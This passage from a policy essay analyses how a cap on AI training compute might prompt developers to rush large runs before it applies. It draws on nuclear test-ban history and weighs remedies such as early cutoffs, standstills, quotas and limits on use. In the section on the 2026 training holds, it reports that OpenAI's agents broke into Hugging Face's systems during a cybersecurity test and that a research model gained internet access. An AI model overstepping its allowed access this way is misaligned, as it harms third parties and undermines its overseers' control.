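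Power is harder to find at short notice. Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts. Data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a long run would also fall somewhat short of the totals above.

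More compute does not guarantee a better model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Techniques that work in small trials often fail in large runs. Training data may also run short. According to the forecast in the LessWrong post, a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would have less than a quarter of the data it could use.

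Normally a developer can learn from a poor result and try again, but if a run went wrong six months into an eight-month schedule, there would be no time to start over before the cap. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, though, so they could still keep the last good one.

Rushing could also leave less time for safety testing. If the cutoff were the end of training, a developer could test the finished model afterwards, but would have little time to pause training and investigate a warning sign. If the cutoff were the release date, the developer would have to divide the last weeks between training and testing. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a rush to the largest possible run would produce the models that most needed careful testing.

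Rival countries could not rush equally. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Huawei has equipped with its own chips, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A developer using all of Colossus 2 could therefore train with about 14 times as much compute as one using Huawei's site for the same time. A long delay between agreeing a cap and applying it could widen the American lead, so the Chinese government would have good reason to ask for a short delay.

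### How the gains compare with those from nuclear tests

Large nuclear tests and large training runs both produce something that remains useful and legal to use after the limit takes effect. Rushing to do either can also divert resources from longer-term research.

The advantage from a nuclear test probably lasts longer than the advantage from a training run. A laboratory that kept to the 150 kt limit could not have measured a warhead at 500 kt, however much its methods improved. Better simulations later reduced the need for such measurements, but they relied on data from earlier tests. A developer under a compute cap could eventually use better algorithms to match a larger model trained before the cap, unless progress depended on scale or governments restricted research on algorithms.

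In the short run, though, a model trained before a cap is worth more than a warhead design tested before the treaty's limit. A developer with the largest model anyone could lawfully own would have customers immediately, whereas a government still had to build the warheads it had tested.

A rush to train before a cap could also go further beyond past experience than the rush to test did. American testers carried out more tests at yields they had reached before, and the largest of the twelve had a much lower yield than the Aleutian test of 1971. Developers would be trying to train a larger model than anyone had before. They would learn what it could do only after training it, and by then they might already qualify to keep it.

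## How could a rush be foreseen and discouraged?

Outsiders could probably see preparations for a record-breaking training run months ahead, because a developer would need new chips and electricity for it. They might get no warning of a smaller run that still exceeded a cap, since large developers already have enough chips to pass 10^25 FLOP within days. A government can't rely on spotting a rush, so to prevent one it has to remove the reason for hurrying, mainly by setting an early cutoff date and limiting what developers may do with models they train after it.

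### Warning signs

In June 1974 Admiral Moorer wanted a careful study of Soviet test sites for signs that testing was speeding up. Colby knew that the Soviets were preparing tests but, according to the State Department's minutes, could not be certain whether one of them would be underground or in the air. The American rush was easier to foresee, because senators debated the extra money for high-yield tests in December 1974, five months before the first test that certainly exceeded 150 kt.

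A rush to train AI models could leave several kinds of trace.

| Sign | How early it could appear | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power contracts | Two years or more before a new site opens | Runs at sites that already have power |
| Satellite images of data centres | One to two years, during construction | What the chips are computing |
| Chip orders | Several months to a year | Chips that the developer already has |
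| Filings for investors | Weeks to months | Plans that a company leaves out |
| Advance notice of large runs | As early as the law requires | Runs that a developer hides or splits up |
| Staff reports | From the first planning meetings | Projects that few people know about |

*Possible warning signs of a rush to train before a cap. The times are rough estimates based on construction schedules and past chip purchases.*

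With a lead time like the 1974 treaty's, a developer could not finish a new one-gigawatt data centre before the cap took effect, so new power contracts would mostly reveal developers who had expected the cap. After the announcement, more useful signs would be faster work on sites already under construction, or one company renting computing capacity from several others.

Companies order chips early in a rush, but outsiders may not hear about the orders until months later. Chinese companies had been stockpiling memory chips for roughly half a year before Reuters reported it in August 2024. Outsiders also can't tell from an order whether the buyer will use the chips to train models or to serve customers.

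These signs would help little with chips already in place. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra, its largest at the time, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If those chips only matched H100s and ran at 40% of their rated speed, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A developer could do a run of that size at an existing site such as Colossus 2, without any new construction that satellites could photograph.

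A developer could also rush by using its existing chips differently, much as American testers raised their yields without testing more often. If it cancelled hundreds of experiments and used their chips for one enormous training run, its electricity use would stay about the same.

Outsiders would need information from inside the company to see that. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. Each company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, after an independent auditor had checked it. The summary would combine experiments and the training of more capable models in one category, so it would not reveal a shift from one to the other, though the auditor could see the shift in the logs.

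Dean and Larsen believe extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is precise enough to detect a general slowdown or a very large run, but not to enforce a low cap. A developer that hid 6% of Colossus 2's capacity could pass 10^25 FLOP in just over three days.

The law could also require notice of large runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model. Regulators would then learn of a run on its first day, which is useful warning if the run lasts eight months but almost none if it lasts three days. They would have more warning if developers had to give notice when they reserved the chips, although some announced runs would never take place.

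Company filings can also reveal changes of plan. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay of a training run to prospective investors on 26 October 2026, five weeks before Amodei announced it. The post is otherwise scornful of the delay, but its author believes the filing because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company that moved a large run forward might have to disclose that too, if it was expensive enough to matter to investors.

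Employees would be the first to know of a rush, and could report it while the company was still planning it. But they may fear for their jobs, or favour the rush themselves. An outside auditor has less to lose by reporting one. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are to monitor the safety of models, so the government would have to ask them to check training schedules as well.

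### What signatories owe before a treaty binds them

International law already places a modest duty on countries that have signed a treaty but not ratified it. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) obliges them to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty lasts until a country makes clear that it does not intend to join. A country that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait is unduly long.

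The duty would have been a weak argument against the American tests of 1975 and 1976. The convention entered into force only in 1980, and the United States has signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law. More importantly, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty explicitly allowed large tests until 31 March 1976, and a government can hardly defeat a treaty's purpose by doing what its text permits.

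The same would be true of a compute treaty that only gave a starting date. Its drafters could strengthen the duty by stating that the treaty's purpose includes preventing large training runs between signature and that date. Even then, Article 18 would bind governments, not companies, so each government would need power under its own law to stop a developer. A government could also escape the duty by renouncing its signature, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

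Article 25 of the same convention provides a firmer option by letting governments agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. They could apply the cap from the day they signed and leave inspections and penalties until after ratification.

### A standstill from signature

That would be a standstill in legal form. A standstill can also be just a promise, like Kennedy's in June 1963 not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. A standstill works by leaving no time in which the act is still permitted. Developers could keep their chips running to serve customers and train smaller models.

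A promise to wait is hard to keep if the treaty fully exempts whatever exists when it takes effect. In the earlier example with two rivals, each kept 70% of the value of acting early, and each was willing to wait if it trusted the other. With a full exemption, a side that breaks the promise can expect 8 instead of 6.8, even if its rival keeps the promise. Governments should therefore exclude from the exemption any model trained in breach of a standstill.

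Developers could avoid a standstill by training before signature, and some would say that their runs were already under way. The standstill could also last much longer than anyone intended, as the American and Soviet promises of 1976 did. An expiry date would reduce that risk, but developers might prepare for the day the standstill ended, as Soviet testers apparently did before the moratorium ended in 1961.

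### Earlier cutoff dates

Governments can keep a long lead time and still discourage a rush if they move the cutoff date back to the announcement or earlier. Developers could train large AI models until the cap applied, as they would have done anyway, but would then have to stop using them. In the model described earlier, *g* for those AI models would fall to zero, so developers would gain nothing by rushing.

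The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based its first limit on consumption from before it was signed. Governments signed it in September 1987, and the limit took effect in July 1989, a slightly longer lead time than the 1974 treaty's. The limit froze industrialised countries' consumption at its 1986 level, so a country could not raise its allowance by producing more in 1987 or 1988, although companies could still stockpile chemicals for later use.

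A developer might try to evade an early cutoff by claiming that it had finished a model sooner than it did. To prevent this, regulators could ask each developer to register a digital fingerprint of every finished model on the cutoff date. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and changing even one weight produces a different code. Regulators would not need to see the weights, and nobody could add a model to the list later. Regulators would need to refuse unfinished models, or developers would register hundreds of them in case they proved useful.

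An early cutoff would not stop the ordinary growth of training runs during the lead time. If lawmakers consider any model above the cap dangerous, they would also need to shorten the lead time.

### Short lead times and speed limits

A shorter lead time would limit the size a training run could reach before a cap took effect, just as cutting the lead time from 31 days to six in October 2023 left Nvidia less time for early deliveries. Using all of Colossus 2, a developer could reach about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 31 days, but only 3 × 10^26 in six. Both totals are far above 10^25, so a cap that low would prevent a rush only if it took effect immediately.

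A developer could get round this by preparing a run in advance, with the data and code ready before the announcement and a large number of chips kept available. Most would find this too expensive to do on a rumour, though a company that had already planned a large run for that month could start it early.

Governments could also limit how fast anyone may compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four set a numerical cap on the compute used in a training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of these, both with a cap of 10^27, also limit processing speed, one to 10^19 operations per second and the other to 10^20.

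A limit on data centres' computing speed that applied from signature would slow down any rush and give inspectors more time to notice it. At 10^20 operations per second, a run would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. At 10^19, it would take more than three years. Developers could evade the limit by spreading a run over several sites, unless regulators counted linked sites together. The limit would also restrict large data centres that only served customers, which would make it expensive for companies that do not intend to rush.

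### Runs in progress

Any cap that takes effect on a set date needs a rule for training runs already under way. If lawmakers exempt every run that starts before the cutoff, a developer can start one on the last day and keep it going. A year of training on Colossus 2 would add almost 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

Counting a run's total compute, including operations from before the effective date, closes that gap. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer whose run had reached 8 × 10^24 FLOP on that date could add only 2 × 10^24 more. The EU's trigger threshold already counts earlier operations in full.

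The drawback is that developers partway through a lawful run when the cap takes effect might lose months of work. Some would try to split one large run into several small ones and merge the results, so regulators would have to add up the compute used to train every part of the merged model. If developers could keep a partly trained model that was already over the cap, they would also have a reason to train it as far as possible before the cap took effect.

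Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with unfinished factories. The protocol let a country add a factory's output to its allowance if the country had begun building the factory, or signed a contract for it, before the protocol was signed on 16 September 1987. National legislation also had to have provided for the factory before 1987, so a contract signed in haste just before the ceremony was not enough. The factory had to be finished by the end of 1990. A compute treaty could likewise require evidence from well before the announcement, such as a budget or a reservation of chips, and limit the total compute of each exempted run.

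Governments could collect this evidence through matched declarations. On the day they signed, each would list the training runs its developers had in progress, with their locations, start dates, compute used so far and planned totals. Only listed runs could continue. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged comparable lists of missiles and their locations under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. The declarations would reduce the fear that a rival had already started rushing, but they would not make rushing less profitable for a developer with no rivals.

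A government might leave secret runs off its list, or pad the list with runs that had hardly started. Checking the list would be difficult in the first months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, would have intelligence agencies and police locate AI chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring power use, inspecting sites and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips. Declarations would also reveal competitors' plans to each other, though governments could limit this by giving the details only to inspectors.

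### Transitional quotas

A quota would let a small number of large training runs go ahead after the cap began. Developers would have less reason to hurry, because waiting would not necessarily limit them to small runs. In 1974, Schlesinger asked for a similar quota for large nuclear tests.

If the quota limited only the number of runs, developers would make each one as large as they could. It would also need to limit compute, for example to three runs of no more than 10^26 FLOP each. The 1992 American law on nuclear tests offers a model for a further safeguard. Under the version in the Congressional Record, the president had to tell Congress each year how many tests of each type were necessary for safety, and was not entitled to the law's maximum.

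The hardest question is who gets the places. If regulators awarded them according to past compute, developers would have a reason to use more compute beforehand, as Costello and Grainger found for pollution rights. An auction avoids this but favours the richest companies. A government could also reserve the places for purposes such as safety research, but it would then have to judge whether each developer's stated purpose was genuine.

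### Making an early model worth less

Exemptions that expire reduce the gain from training early, but only if they are short compared with the time rivals need to catch up. Suppose that what a grandfathered model earns above its lawful alternative is proportional to its remaining lead (measured in logarithms), and that this lead shrinks steadily to zero over *T* years. An exemption of *x* years, with *x* no longer than *T*, then preserves this share of the extra earnings:

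s = 1 − (1 − x/T)²

If the model was trained with ten times the capped compute and algorithms improve threefold a year, *T* is about 2.1 years. A one-year exemption then preserves 73% of the extra earnings, and a two-year exemption preserves nearly all of them. An exemption of two years, the length the EU chose for its duties, would therefore discourage almost no one from rushing.

In the earlier numerical example, the extra value was 4, the chance that the limit would bind was 0.8 and the cost of acting early was 2. The developer hurries if 0.8 × 4*s* is greater than 2, which means that *s* is greater than 0.625. An exemption shorter than about ten months would stop the developer from hurrying. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the exemption would have to be shorter than five months.

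Owners would ask for extensions as the expiry date approached, and their customers would probably support them. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems once. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by letting customers move gradually to smaller models.

An exemption can instead lapse when the owner modifies the model. This prevents a developer from adding newer techniques to old weights, but it may also discourage repairs. A rule could allow security fixes and training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, while any other further training would end the exemption. Developers would sometimes label a capability improvement as a fix, so regulators would need to test the model before and after each change.

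### Limits on use

Developers train models to use them, so a cap on training alone would leave the main benefit of a rush in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large training runs but warns that much of the danger will probably come from further training of existing models, or from running them. This supports limiting the use of large models as well.

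The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a strong precedent from arms control. It obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all such missiles they already had, so neither could have gained a lasting advantage by building more just before it took effect.

A full ban on using above-cap models would remove services many people rely on, so a narrower limit is more likely. The owner of such a model could keep selling it but could not use it to develop better AI. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a temporary version of this limit that would apply to new frontier models. The proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has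 begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

Lifland, a forecaster who favours a much longer pause, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement.

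Companies could get around the rule by describing capabilities research as safety research. Much work serves both purposes, which is why Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work. A narrow limit on use would also not affect the owner's ordinary sales, so it would remove only part of the commercial reason for rushing.

### The training holds of 2026

OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 that it could interrupt its largest projects, which developers sometimes argue they cannot do. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

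OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company wanted to try its new safeguards on smaller runs first. It restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the delay.

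These decisions show that a company can put a large training run on hold, keep its business going and start again, though the holds had drawbacks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security and said that its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its training teams, to safety and related work, and is moving over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

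A voluntary hold of a few weeks is still much easier to accept than a standstill before a cap. OpenAI expected to do its run later, and did. Under a standstill, a developer would have to give up an above-cap run for good, just when it would be most valuable. OpenAI also chose when its hold began and ended, and could have lifted it if a rival had moved ahead. We can't infer from OpenAI's hold whether a company would wait for a year, or obey an order to stop that it thought was mistaken.

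The held run was also reinforcement learning, which improves a model that already exists. Holding it does not show what would happen to a main training run that was months old and had taken up most of a company's chips. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause.

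Such a delay may set a company back against its competitors while hardly slowing the field as a whole. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay of this kind postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

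Outsiders could check very little of this. They never saw Anthropic's original schedule and have no independent way to tell when training begins, as Tech Trenches points out. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A standstill between rival countries would need much better evidence than a company's own announcement.

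### Objections

An early cutoff can apply only to what owners do with a model once the cap is in force, so it need not punish anyone for training one. This matters because developers would object that the cutoff punishes them for something that was lawful at the time, and the American constitution forbids laws that do that.

American courts also give lawmakers some room to make non-criminal laws retroactive. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that reached back slightly more than a year, although the taxpayer had relied on the old rule. A developer might still demand compensation for a model it could no longer use, and a court might give weight to the size of its investment. Setting the cutoff on the day of a public announcement would avoid most of the unfairness, since anyone who trained a model afterwards would have known the risk.

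If lawmakers imposed a limit by surprise, they would have no chance to consult engineers about how to count compute or to prepare inspections, and a badly drafted rule could stop harmless work or miss dangerous work. To reduce this risk, they could announce a simple, temporary freeze at once and use the following months to consult on the permanent cap. The freeze would rely on declarations and warning signs at first, which is a real weakness, although the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to their 150 kt limit for fourteen years before the verification rules took effect.

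Some governments may refuse to sign unless they have time to finish work they have begun. American agencies took this position in 1974, and a president who ignored them might have lost their support for the treaty. The two sides can allow this without an open-ended lead time if they name the unfinished runs, limit their size and forbid all others. A government that can't say which runs it needs probably just wants the extra time.

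Rumours are the hardest problem to solve. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the American government had announced anything, and a cap that took two years to negotiate would give developers plenty of warning. Lawmakers could set the cutoff date at the first formal proposal instead of the final agreement. But developers would learn to expect this and act even earlier, as in Nash's point about pollution rights.

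The rush would at least be smaller at that stage, because developers have less reason to spend money ahead of a limit that may never happen. In the numerical example, even a fully exempt developer would wait if it thought the cap had less than a 50% chance of binding. Buying chips is easier to justify than training a huge model early, since the chips remain useful with or without a cap. Developers would therefore probably respond to early rumours mainly by preparing, and a government could still prevent the training run they were preparing for.

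### Matching remedies to incentives

In the model, an actor with enough time rushes if p(gV − W) > a. Lowering *p*, the chance that the limit will bind, would discourage a rush only by making the limit less credible, so the remedies change the other terms or the time available.

| Remedy | Term of the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill from signature | Time available | No time to act lawfully after signature |
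| Cutoff at or before the announcement | *g* | Zero for models trained after the cutoff |
| Short lead time or immediate effect | Time available, *a* | Smaller runs, at a higher cost |
| Speed limit | Time available | Less compute before the deadline |
| Counting total compute | Time available | No gain from merely starting a run |
| Transitional quota | *W* | A better lawful alternative for those who get a place |
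| Exemption that expires or lapses on modification | *g* | Smaller, if the exemption is short or the model soon needs changes |
| Limits on use | *g* | Smaller, or zero if the owner may not use the model at all |
| Matched declarations | *W*, as each rival expects it | Less fear of falling behind by waiting |

*How each remedy changes the incentive to train before a cap. V is the value of the large model, W the value of the best lawful alternative, g the share of V that the owner keeps under the cap, and a the extra cost of acting early.*
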